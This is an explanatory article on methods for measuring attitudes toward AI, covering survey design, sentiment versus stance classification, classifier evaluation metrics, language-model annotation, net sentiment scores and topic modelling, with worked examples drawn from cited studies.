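# Measuring public and elite attitudes toward AI with surveys and automated text analysis

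## What is measured and how a measure is judged

Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) are people's favourable or unfavourable views of the technology, particular uses of it and policies on it. Researchers, governments and companies measure them mainly with surveys and automated text analysis. In a survey, they ask a sample of people the same questions and count the answers. In automated text analysis, they collect news articles, social media posts or speeches and use software to label each text, for instance as hopeful or fearful about AI. Repeating either measurement gives a trend, and at least one survey of support for AI now runs daily.

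Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of 1,872 survey questions about AI from 218 studies dated between 2014 and 2023. They argue that public opinion will shape both where AI policy should go and where it will go. They also call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it lacks a settled theory and standard questions, and they report that researchers have done little to test whether the questions measure what they are supposed to. AI is also hard to ask about, because one respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a self-driving car.

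### What a single post can show

Take an invented post: "So happy our senator is voting to ban AI chatbots before they take any more jobs!"

Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text, whereas stance is whether the text is for or against a particular target. A sentiment classifier, a program that sorts texts by tone, should mark a cheerful post supporting a ban on AI chatbots as positive. The post's stance is against the chatbots but for the ban. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, had people label more than 4,000 tweets for both properties and found that knowing a tweet's sentiment helps to determine its stance but is not enough on its own. A text can also show a stance on a target it doesn't mention. For example, a reader can infer something about a writer's view of Donald Trump from a tweet calling Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in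 the Republican line-up.

*Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to the method, defines stance more strictly, as how a person would answer a proposition. This is useful in practice because the researcher has to write the proposition down. The invented post shows how its writer would answer "governments should ban AI chatbots" but not "AI will do more good than harm in the long run." An unknown answer is different from a neutral one. In the tweets that Mohammad and colleagues collected, annotators found evidence that the writer was neutral in fewer than 1% of cases; far more often, the text gave no clue to the writer's stance.

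An attitude is a person's settled favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, and no text or survey answer shows it directly. Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes*, distinguish attitudes from beliefs and feelings. Researchers can check at least some beliefs against outside evidence, such as the belief that chatbots have cut employment in call centres, but they can hardly check an evaluation this way. A person's feelings can also differ from their attitude, as when someone enjoys talking to a chatbot but wants it off the market. Albarracin and colleagues also count judgements formed on the spot as attitudes. This makes opinion harder to track, because a respondent who had never thought about AI regulation before the interview will usually still give an answer, which may be different a month later.

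A frame is the way a text defines an issue. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) describes framing as picking out some aspects of something and making them prominent, in order to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. The invented post has a problem (lost jobs), a cause (chatbots) and a remedy (a ban). Another writer could take the same stance in a different frame by demanding the ban to protect children's privacy. Frames can also change survey answers. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 of them, 72% of subjects chose it over a gamble, compared with 22% when the same programme was described as letting 400 die.

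### Why salience is hard to pin down

Salience is how much attention an issue gets or how important people think it is. Entman uses the word for the prominence of a detail within a text, but political scientists usually apply it to whole issues, which is the sense that matters for tracking AI. Their standard measure is a survey question about the most important problem facing the country. A count of posts may also provide some evidence of salience, though a single post provides almost none.

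*On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) argues that asking people to name the most important problem mixes how much an issue matters to them with how far current policy or conditions are from what they want. In the paper's model, the strength of an issue as an "important problem" is the product of the two. Suppose a voter places half her total concern on health care and a fifth on AI. Health policy is one step from her ideal, AI policy is three steps away, and she is satisfied with everything else. The products are 0.5 for health care and 0.6 for AI, so she names AI, although health care matters to her more than twice as much. If AI policy then moved two steps toward her ideal, its product would fall to 0.2 and she would name health care, even though she cares about AI as much as before. The number of people who name AI can also rise because a war ended or the economy recovered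 and they had to name a different problem.

Asking about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does little to help. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared answers to the two questions and found them strikingly similar. They concluded that an effective measure of issue importance "remains elusive".

### The public and the elite

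In most surveys, "the public" means a country's adult population. It is harder to say who belongs to the elite. Hoffmann-Lange's *Studying Elite vs Mass Opinion* (2008) gives the customary definition: people who can influence important decisions because they hold leading positions in powerful institutions and organisations. She adds that influence declines gradually, with no clear cutoff, and that the relevant people change with the subject. For AI, the elite consists of the researchers, legislators, officials and company leaders with unusual influence over the technology. Researchers fit the customary definition least well, since many of them don't hold leading positions, but Hoffmann-Lange counts academic expertise among the sources of power in modern societies. She expects elites to differ from the public in their attitudes because they know more about public affairs and deal with them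 regularly. If she is right, a survey of one group cannot substitute for a survey of the other.

### From population to trend

Every measure of attitudes, whether it starts from survey answers or from texts, goes through the same steps. Survey methodologists have long catalogued the errors that can enter along the way, and *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) extended the catalogue to online posts. The table adapts that scheme to attitudes toward AI. A corpus is the collection of texts a study analyses.

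| Link | In a survey | In text analysis | Error that can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | All adults in a country | The people whose views the texts should reflect | Coverage error: some people are on no contact list, or never use the platform |
| Sample or corpus | Those whom pollsters reach and who agree to answer | The texts that a search retrieves | Sampling and nonresponse error in surveys; selection error when search terms miss relevant texts or catch irrelevant ones |
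| Question or text | The wording that respondents see | Whatever people chose to write | Response error: poor recall, or a wish to look respectable; platform effects: length limits, moderation and local custom |
| Label | A ticked option, or a coder's category for an open answer | A classifier's category | Processing error; misclassification |
| Aggregate | A weighted percentage | A share of texts or a net score | Adjustment error: weights that correct for age but not for interest in AI; prolific users who count many times over |
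| Trend | The same question, wave after wave | The same search, month after month | Drift: the line moves because the instrument, the platform's users or the meaning of "AI" changed |

The two methods differ most at the third link. Pollsters design their question, but respondents know they are being studied. Text analysts observe what people write without being asked, but have to guess what prompted it.

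Errors near the start of the chain are often the hardest to repair. An analyst who searches for "AI" can later filter out posts about a footballer with those initials, but must collect data again to include posts that say only "ChatGPT" or "the robots". Sampling creates a similar problem for surveys. Among 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues examined, 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments to make the sample resemble the population, and only 18% used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection.

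Aggregation can mislead even when every label is correct. A common summary for texts is the net sentiment score, which is positive texts minus negative texts, divided by their sum, on a scale from -100 to +100. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics in which 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% saw the two as equal. The same formula gives these answers a score of -33, which makes the public look pessimistic but leaves out the largest group, the 43% who saw risks and benefits as equal.

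A measure used to track trends should give the same result when nothing has changed, a property called test-retest reliability. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely improves that fast, so the model is suspect. A sudden jump in attitudes toward AI is harder to interpret, because the technology changes quickly enough that the jump could be real. The trend data alone cannot show whether opinion changed or the measure was unreliable.

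### Scoring the labels

The labelling step has its own standard tests. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 1,000 posts are hostile to AI. Human readers, following a codebook (the written rules for assigning labels), judge 200 of them hostile. A classifier flags 220 posts as hostile, including 160 of the 200 that the readers identified.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
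| Flagged | 160 | 60 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 740 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly hostile, here 160 / 220, or 0.73. Recall is the share of truly hostile posts that the classifier finds, here 160 / 200, or 0.80. Raising one usually lowers the other. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) paid crowd workers to label New York Times paragraphs. For military uses of AI, precision was 0.81 and recall, by an approximate count, was 1.00 when one worker's vote was enough. When two votes were required, precision rose to 1.00 and recall fell to 0.59.

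F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.76. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than the ordinary average is. For example, a program that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.20. Its F1 would be 0.33, compared with an ordinary average of 0.60.

Accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier labels correctly, is (160 + 740) / 1,000, or 0.90. That overstates how well the classifier works, because a program that never flagged anything would score 0.80. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The readers call 20% of posts hostile and the classifier 22%. If they labelled independently, they would agree on "hostile" for 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4% of posts and on "not hostile" for 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4%, for a total of 66.8%. Kappa is the agreement achieved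 beyond that level, divided by the maximum possible beyond it. Here that is (0.90 - 0.668) / (1 - 0.668), or about 0.70, compared with zero for the program that flags nothing.

The classifier's estimate of the overall share of hostile posts is more accurate than its individual labels. It labels 22% of posts hostile when the true share is 20%, because its 40 misses offset 40 of its 60 false alarms. These errors may not offset each other in next month's posts.

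All these scores depend on treating the readers' labels as correct, but readers disagree. Mohammad and colleagues had at least eight crowd workers judge the stance of each tweet, and on average 73% of them chose the majority label. The researchers then set aside the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% agreed, and average agreement on the rest rose to 82%. Removing ambiguous tweets is a sensible way to get clean data, but it makes the test easier than actual use, where a classifier must label ambiguous posts too.

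### Two kinds of validity

A high kappa shows that a program reproduces its readers' labels. Whether the resulting index measures attitudes to AI is a question of validity, which Jacobs and Wallach treat as a matter of degree. Two of the aspects of validity they distinguish matter most here. Convergent validity is how closely a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Predictive validity, in their usage, is how well a measure predicts related facts that did not go into it, and it bears more on the measure's usefulness than on its meaning.

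For AI governance, the relevant form of predictive validity is the demanding one, in which a measure predicts a later outcome better than a simple baseline does. A baseline might be the guess that next year's legislature will introduce as many AI bills as this year's. Without a baseline, almost any rising series will seem to predict any other in years when AI coverage and AI legislation are both growing.

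A measure can pass the convergent test and fail the predictive one. Sometimes this happens because the measures that agree share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of reoffending risk scores that use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. These scores will probably agree with one another, which hides the difference between arrests and crimes. Likewise, two sentiment indexes built on the same word list would both score a cheerfully worded call to ban AI as favorable to AI. A sound measure can also fail the predictive test. Ten careful surveys might all find that most people want stricter rules, and legislators might still do nothing, because voters rank other issues higher or because companies lobby well.

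A measure can also predict events without tracking public attitudes. The number of news stories about AI, for example, might predict new bills because journalists and legislators react to the same events, yet be unrelated to what surveys find about whether people like AI. A forecaster could still use the count, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of public opinion.

Convergent validity is the extent to which measures from surveys, news and social media agree about what people think of AI, after analysts correct for labelling errors. Predictive validity is the extent to which any of these measures, of the public or of the elite, has predicted regulation or the conduct of AI companies better than a simple baseline. Both determine how much the people who govern AI safety can rely on these measures, and for which purposes.

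## Classifying sentiment and stance in text about AI

Most research on attitudes to AI still relies on surveys. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025 and found that nearly 60% used surveys, while 4.4% analysed social media data and 3.2% analysed news. Text studies usually need a classifier because researchers can't read millions of posts themselves. The three main kinds, in roughly the order they became common, are word lists, fine-tuned transformers, and large language models that follow written instructions.

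An invented post helps show how sentiment and stance differ: "ChatGPT fixed my very bad code in ten seconds. Great, can't wait to be unemployed." The writer likes the product, fears its effect on jobs, and expresses that fear sarcastically.

### Word lists

A sentiment dictionary is a list of words with a score for each, such as 0.7 for "good" and 0.8 for "great". A program looks up the words of a text and averages the scores it finds. Some dictionaries also adjust for neighbouring words. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) gives the example of "very", which might multiply the next word's score by 1.15, so that "very good" scores 1.15 × 0.7 = 0.805. VADER, a popular dictionary for social media, works this way.

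Suppose a list scores "great" at 0.8, "bad" at -0.7 and "unemployed" at -0.5. The invented post then contains scores of 0.8, -0.805 (for "very bad") and -0.5, which average -0.17, so the program labels it negative. The label is plausible, but two of the scores behind it are misleading, because "bad" describes the writer's own code and "great" is sarcastic. If the list omitted "unemployed", the average would be almost zero and the post would count as neutral.

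Word lists take very little computing power, even on millions of texts. They give the same result every time, and anyone can trace a score back to the words behind it. However, they can misscore words that are used differently in writing about AI. Engineers use "loss", "error" and "adversarial attack" to describe routine work, but a list may count these terms as negative. A list that treats "intelligence" as a positive word scores every mention of "artificial intelligence" as slightly positive.

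Sentiment dictionaries have performed poorly when tested against human readers. *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) compared trained coders, crowd workers, dictionaries and machine learning on Dutch economic headlines. Human coders did best, followed by machine learning, which substantially outperformed the dictionaries. None of the dictionaries came close to acceptable validity. *What's the Tone?*, also on Dutch economic news, found that dictionaries matched manual coding no better on headlines than on full articles. A small tailor-made list did as well as large established ones, because performance depended more on the number of relevant keywords in a list than on the number of emotional words. Dutch economic news is very different from English posts about chatbots, but both use specialised vocabulary that general-purpose lists weren't built for.

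The choice of dictionary can also determine the result. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021), in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using ‘off-the-shelf’ dictionaries*, computed 37 dictionary-based scores on a single large news corpus and related them to approval of the US president. Whether the relationship was statistically significant depended on the score they used. A researcher could therefore get a preferred result by trying several dictionaries and reporting only one.

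These problems affect at least one well-known finding about AI. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* analysed 7,840 articles and concluded that liberal-leaning outlets are more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones, apparently because they worry more about AI magnifying social biases. According to PsyPost's *liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence*, the researchers measured emotional tone with a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, which counts positive and negative words. An article about discriminatory hiring software will contain many negative words even if its writer wants more AI in hospitals. Some of the partisan gap may therefore reflect what the outlets chose to cover rather than what they think of the technology.

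### Fine-tuned transformers

A transformer is a neural network that represents each word in the context of the words around it. Developers first train a model such as RoBERTa to predict hidden words in a huge body of text. Researchers then fine-tune it by showing it texts that people have labelled and adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels. Given a new post, the model produces a probability for each category, such as 0.62 for negative, 0.30 for neutral and 0.08 for positive, and the most probable category becomes the label. Because the representation of "great" depends on the rest of the sentence, a transformer can label "Great, can't wait to be unemployed" as negative if its training included enough similar sarcasm.

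The main work is labelling the examples. Griswold and colleagues used 250 hand-scored tweets per target, 200 for training and 50 for testing. Many researchers avoid this work by downloading a model someone else has fine-tuned. Such a model is free and runs on modest hardware, but its categories and examples come from another project. If its training ended before November 2022, its training data won't include the word "ChatGPT".

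Appiah and Htait (2025), in *AI in the Public Eye*, applied a fine-tuned RoBERTa model to 133,004 posts about AI published on Twitter, YouTube and Reddit between 2017 and 2024. The model labelled 46.09% of the posts negative, 39.29% neutral and 14.62% positive. In a 2024 poster on the study, they identify it as a publicly downloadable model built to classify sentiment in tweets. *Methodological Variation in Studying Staff and Student Perceptions of AI* (2026) applied a closely related model to focus-group transcripts and reports that that model was trained on more than 124 million tweets.

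A sentiment model trained on a lot of informal English still takes only the post as input, so there is nowhere to specify a target. Appiah and Htait describe 46% of posts as expressing negative sentiment about AI, but the model measured how many were negative in tone. One cluster of common words in their corpus includes "god", "jesus", "evil" and "beast". Someone who calls AI the beast of Revelation probably opposes it, but a post that angrily mocks that view is also negative, and its writer may love AI.

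Some transformers do accept a target. Griswold and colleagues tested one that takes a text and a hypothesis and estimates whether the text implies the hypothesis. A researcher studying attitudes toward AI could pair each post with the hypothesis "The writer wants AI development to slow down." This restores the advantage of defining stance as an answer to a proposition, though the model may still misjudge whether a post implies the hypothesis.

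### Language-model annotation

In language-model annotation, a researcher writes coding instructions in ordinary language, sends them to a large language model with each text, and records the category in the reply. The researcher can name the target in the instructions and doesn't need thousands of hand-labeled texts for training, although checking the model's labels still requires some.

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, turned to this method after several older, off-the-shelf sentiment classifiers failed to reach an acceptable Cohen's kappa against human labels. They had collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in the nine weeks after its launch on 30 November 2022. The older classifiers also struggled with multiple languages, which was a serious problem because about a third of the tweets were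 not in English.

The team then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Their prompt defined a positive stance as a favourable view of ChatGPT "and its impact", a negative stance as an unfavourable view or concerns, and a neutral stance as no particular preference. They instructed the model to answer only with 1, 2 or 3, and set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that repeated runs would give nearly the same answers.

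To develop the prompt, one author and two assistants independently labelled 500 random tweets. Their agreement was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of labellers. After the model had labelled all the tweets, one author checked a new random sample of 500. Accuracy was 0.87 and kappa was 0.78, with F1 scores of 0.87 for positive and neutral tweets and 0.85 for negative tweets. Using a new sample was good practice, since a prompt usually scores higher on the tweets used to write it. Still, the final figures measure agreement with one person, on a task where three people had agreed only moderately.

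Another weakness is that the prompt requires a single number, even though the writer of the invented post likes ChatGPT but dreads its impact. Separate questions about the product and its effects on society would have captured both views.

Of the tweets, 51.0% were neutral and 30.6% positive, which leaves about 18% negative. Users were more likely to post positive tweets if their occupations demanded more mathematics, and less likely if their occupations demanded more writing. On 10 December 2022, a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and the tweet drew many negative responses from writers, editors and art directors.

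Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that the discussion became more critical because sceptics joined it, rather than because early enthusiasts changed their minds. Later arrivals were less positive, but the effect was small, at about 0.001 points for each day of delay on a scale from -1 to +1. The regression uses each user's average stance, so early users may also have become less positive without this appearing in the results.

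Giving each post several labels can reveal concerns that a single sentiment label would hide. *Global Sentiment Toward Health AI at the Dawn of the ChatGPT Era* (Wass, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 388,009 English posts from 2023 for overall sentiment and for whether they presented health AI as useful, safe, private, ethical, trustworthy and of good quality. About 65% of posts were positive overall, but a third of the posts that discussed privacy expressed a perceived risk.

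The same study tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on 150 hand-labelled posts per question. The prompts gave instructions alone or instructions with examples, each with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 did better on all seven questions. On safety, for example, its F1 was 0.79, against 0.64 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-4 was more expensive, so the study used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the full corpus. It reports that 65.26% of posts were positive, with a 95% confidence interval from 65.11% to 65.4%. That interval reflects only sampling error. The classifier's F1 for sentiment was 0.71, so the estimate could easily be wrong by several percentage points, and analysts need to correct for classification errors.

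Much stronger models have since replaced the ones used in these two studies. Newer projects also cover more than written posts. *Memes > Doom* (2026), for example, used Claude and Codex, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, to help analyse 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos about AI. Better models should make fewer mistakes with sarcasm and jargon, but they cannot settle cases on which people disagree. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as supporting, opposing or neutral, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. A language model did about as well as a graduate student on this task. In 150 of 160 comparisons, it came at least as close to the consensus of three students as the fourth student did, counting ties.

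A better model also cannot fix a bad coding rule, because it would reproduce the rule's errors. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) examined what Reddit users think of data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers. Its coding rules label a post "against" if it reports that a data centre was rejected, but assign no stance to a post that reports only statistics. Someone who shares news of a rejection may be pleased, dismayed or simply passing on the information. If many towns rejected data centres in one month, measured opposition on Reddit would rise even if no user's opinion had changed.

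Companies update and withdraw their models, so another team may be unable to repeat a study. Griswold and colleagues found that, even at a temperature of zero, scores on a scale from -1 to +1 changed between runs, typically by less than 0.1. Models can also return unusable replies, though this was rare in the ChatGPT study, which had 205 invalid labels among 3.8 million tweets.

### Why tone is a poor substitute for stance

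Griswold and colleagues ran all three kinds of classifier on the same tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump from around the 2020 US election. For tweets by ordinary users, two people scored the stance toward each candidate from -1 to +1, and the researchers compared their average score with each classifier's.

On tweets that mentioned both candidates, VADER's scores had a correlation of -0.1 with the human scores for Biden, so VADER was useless for measuring stance toward him. Without extra tuning, the highest correlation for any dictionary or fine-tuned transformer was 0.54, on tweets that mentioned only Biden. GPT-4o reached 0.78 when asked about stance toward a named candidate. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on hand-scored tweets worked better still, although prompts with examples or step-by-step reasoning sometimes came close.

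GPT-4o is a far more capable model than VADER, so this comparison can't separate the effect of asking about stance from the effect of using a better model. Another test in the same study isolates the effect of the question by keeping the model and tweets the same. The researchers gave the GPT models one prompt asking for a tweet's overall sentiment and another asking for its stance on a named candidate. The sentiment prompt did relatively poorly, especially on tweets about both candidates.

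Sentiment in a post about AI may be directed at a chatbot, its maker, a rival company, a bill or the whole technology. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked Reddit posts that each mentioned a single conversational AI system. Among posts about OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. Among posts about Anthropic, it fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025. A single index of "AI sentiment" built from these posts would depend on which company people were discussing. Even the separate figures need careful interpretation, since a user who is furious that an update made her favourite chatbot worse may be angry because she relies on it.

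*Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) found negative emotion in 66.30% of 3,789 Reddit posts and concerns about academic integrity in 55.90%. It sensibly labelled emotion separately from views on whether AI helps or harms learning. An angry post by a student whose teacher wrongly accused her of using ChatGPT may be aimed at the teacher or the detection software rather than ChatGPT.

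Tone is still worth measuring for some purposes. It may show that a discussion has become more heated, and in product reviews it usually matches the writer's opinion of the product. Tone matches opinion less closely in arguments over policy, because people on both sides are often angry.

### The net sentiment score

With P positive and N negative texts, the formula for the net sentiment score is

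100 × (P - N) / (P + N).

For 300 positive, 200 negative and 500 neutral posts, this gives 100 × 100 / 500 = +20. Some researchers divide by all the texts instead, including the neutral ones, which gives 100 × 100 / 1,000 = +10. Rauchfleisch and colleagues do this in their charts. The table applies both versions to the invented posts and to the results of two studies.

| Texts | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Score without neutrals | Score with neutrals |
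|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 300 | 200 | 500 | +20 | +10 |
| Tweets about ChatGPT (Rauchfleisch and colleagues) | 30.6% | 18.4% | 51.0% | +25 | +12 |
| Posts about AI (Appiah and Htait) | 14.62% | 46.09% | 39.29% | -52 | -31 |

On the first version, three positive posts, two negative ones and 995 neutral ones would also score +20. Including neutral posts in the denominator avoids this, but a surge of factual news posts will then pull the score toward zero even if the balance between supporters and opponents stays the same. It is safest to publish the positive, negative and neutral shares.

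The two studies differ by 77 points on the first version of the score, but this is weak evidence that opinion became more negative, because the studies also differ in what they cover and how they measure it. They cover different periods and platforms (nine weeks on Twitter versus eight years on three platforms) and different topics (ChatGPT versus AI in general). They also use different measures (stance, as classified by a language model, versus tone).

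A score can also change because people start discussing different subjects. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports stance labels for 151,083 Chinese posts. Posts about the future of humans and AI had the largest positive share, 33.8%, while posts about governance and regulation were mostly neutral or informational. If discussion shifted from the future of humans and AI to governance, the overall positive share would fall even if nobody became less favourable to AI. The mix of subjects did change over time, but the study found no evidence of a systematic shift in stance after adjusting for that change and for how the posts were retrieved.

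### Has the news been hostile to AI?

Some AI researchers have long blamed public fear of their work on the press and its frequent use of images from the *Terminator* films. In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) ran an off-the-shelf sentiment tool from Google on news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative.

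Their tool measured tone, so their result alone is weak evidence about the stance of the press. But Fast and Horvitz used crowd workers instead of a sentiment tool and found that 30 years of New York Times coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic about AI. Worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs had grown, however. The two methods are very different, so their compatible results make the finding more credible, at least for the years before ChatGPT.

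More recent studies describe coverage of AI as more negative. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large study of global reporting in which most headlines about AI were neutral but negative ones outnumbered positive ones. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 70,000 headlines and argue that alarmist, fear-inducing language in the news contributes to negative perceptions of AI. These studies looked at headlines, which are often more dramatic than the articles beneath them. Frightening language also doesn't necessarily express opposition to AI. For example, the headline "AI catches deadly cancers that doctors miss" is alarming but favourable to AI. Researchers would have to apply the same stance codebook to articles from both periods to find out whether the press has turned against AI since 2018.

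## Finding topics and frames in text about AI

A stance label leaves out what else a text is about and how its writer frames the issue. Researchers often identify the subjects of a large corpus with a topic model, an algorithm that groups words or documents into recurring themes without a preset list. They usually identify frames by writing a codebook and having people or language models apply it.

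### How a topic model works

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), introduced in 2003, is the classic topic model. It treats a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a probability distribution over words. The probability that a given word in document d is w is

P(w | d) = Σ P(topic | d) × P(w | topic),

summed over all the topics. Suppose a post is 70% about jobs and 30% about cheating, and that "replace" makes up 4% of the words in the jobs topic and 0.1% of those in the cheating topic. The model then expects "replace" to make up 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0283, or about 2.8%, of the post.

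In practice the analyst has only the words, so the program starts with a random guess at the topics and mixtures, then repeatedly adjusts both to make the words in the corpus more probable. It outputs a ranked list of words for each topic but doesn't name the topics. LDA ignores word order, so it treats "AI will replace teachers" and "teachers will replace AI" as the same document.

A structural topic model estimates how the expected share of a document devoted to a topic varies with information about the document, such as its date or source, much as a regression would. It can also let the wording of a topic differ between sources. Researchers can use it to study, for example, whether a topic about jobs grew faster in tabloids than in broadsheets after ChatGPT's launch.

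BERTopic, a newer method, first uses a transformer to convert each whole document into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A second program compresses each list to a handful of numbers, and a third finds dense clusters of documents, leaving any that don't fit unassigned. BERTopic then picks out the words that distinguish each cluster from the others. Because embeddings reflect context, the method can separate two senses of a word. However, it normally assigns each document to a single cluster, so a post about both jobs and cheating counts towards only one of them.

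### What the analyst still decides

Topic models still require human judgement, as a large study of Reddit shows. Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, fitted LDA to 270,929 posts and comments about generative AI from 26 education forums, written between November 2022 and April 2026. They searched for product names as well as "AI", which added 62,468 records that "AI" alone would have missed. They left out "llama", the name of a Meta model, because it mostly referred to the animal. They also removed texts of fewer than 15 words. Most of the very short ones were fragments, but this rule also removed clear opinions such as "AI is great at writing these types of replies". They then reduced words to their dictionary forms and cut the vocabulary from about 38,000 terms to 10,000.

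Yüce and colleagues then tried topic counts from 5 to 60 and chose 18, which had the best combined score for coherence (whether a topic's top words tend to occur together) and diversity (whether different topics have different top words). They dropped one topic that mixed physics homework with programming puzzles. They named the other 17 after reading each topic's top 25 words and some typical posts, and sorted them into five clusters. The largest cluster, academic integrity, covers 37.1% of the records.

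Two people then checked the topics of 583 posts. They agreed on only 43.4% (kappa 0.38), even though both started from the model's answer and changed it only where they thought it was wrong. Many disagreements involved three closely related topics: teachers enforcing rules, AI detectors and false accusations, and personal stories of misconduct. Kappa was higher, at 0.53, for the five broad clusters, and Yüce and colleagues sensibly base their interpretation on these. Their figure of 37.1% for the academic integrity cluster is more reliable than the 12.1% for misconduct enforcement, a topic within it.

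Yüce and colleagues also ran BERTopic on the same records. It returned five topics for five of the six settings they tried and 11 for the other. The 11-topic version separated out posts about the Master of Laws, a degree that law students call an LLM, which LDA could not distinguish from large language models. But it had no counterpart to the LDA topic about AI replacing workers. A researcher who ran only BERTopic might have concluded that students and teachers rarely discuss the subject. The number of topics was small partly because the researchers had chosen a minimum cluster size of 541 records.

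### Unstable topics and misleading scores

Even with the same data and settings, a topic model can produce different topics when its random start changes. Yüce and colleagues fitted their model with six seeds, the numbers that fix the random start, and matched the topics across runs. The word lists of matched topics had an average overlap of about 0.34, measured as the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either. For lists of equal length, that means about half the words on one list also appeared on the other. The version they published had a coherence score 1.7 standard deviations above the average across seeds, so it looked better on that measure than a typical run.

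Researchers have known for years that topic models can give different results when rerun on the same texts. In *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization* (2017), both the top words and the grouping of documents varied considerably across 100 runs of LDA on New York Times articles. Methods based on embeddings have the same weakness. According to *TriTopic* (2026), which proposes a rival method, standard implementations often score only about 0.72 between runs on an index where 1 means identical groupings. Models with few topics, which are the easiest to present to readers, may be the least stable. In *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025), the choice of seed mattered most for LDA with five topics and least with 200.

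Running a topic model many times and keeping the topics that recur helps, but recurring topics can still be wrong. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) generated corpora of artificial documents from predefined topics and fitted LDA 50 times to each corpus. The fitted topics generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics.

Coherence scores are also an unreliable guide. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on 16,917 articles in the philosophy of science. Five philosophy students saw four top words from a topic along with one intruder, and had to pick out the intruder. This is easy when the topic makes sense, as with "turbine" in "essay, exam, plagiarism, professor, turbine". Top2Vec, another method based on embeddings, had the highest coherence scores (0.72 to 0.80, depending on the number of topics), but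 the students found its intruders only 69% of the time, the lowest rate of the six. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence (0.52 to 0.62) but the highest rate, 90%. Some methods happened to get easier intruders, but adjusting for difficulty didn't change the ranking.

Philosophy articles are full of jargon, so the mismatch may be smaller for news. Still, *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) had already reported that human judgements of topics differ from automated scores. An analyst who uses coherence to choose the number of topics may get a model that people find harder to interpret.

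### Topics and frames

Texts on the same topic can frame it in opposite ways. LDA would probably put these two invented sentences in the same topic because they share most of their words: "AI will replace call-centre workers, so tax the companies that use it" and "AI will replace call-centre workers, so help the companies that use it to retrain them." But the first presents the companies as culprits and the second presents them as partners. The same frame can also appear in texts on different topics, as when a writer presents AI as unaccountable corporate power in articles about schools, music and war.

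Researchers often report topics as frames, and Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, points to studies that do this. She uses existing criteria, under which a frame must have recognisable concepts and language, be common in journalism, be easy to tell apart from other frames, and be visible to people other than the researcher who proposed it. "AI and healthcare" would probably not meet these criteria, because it covers both articles that present AI as a solution to staff shortages and articles that present it as a danger to patients.

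Her own method combines close reading with word counts. She read 20 British news articles about generative AI and 20 about big data to identify frames, or recurring ways of presenting each technology, such as "Revolutionary" or "Human-Like". She then searched the full samples of 240 and 248 articles for words that signal each frame and checked the matches in context. The resulting frames are substantive, but one person made all the judgements.

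Topic models can help researchers find candidate frames. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) combines them with linguistic analysis of English and Spanish news and identifies six narratives, including "AI versus human" and "technology as business".

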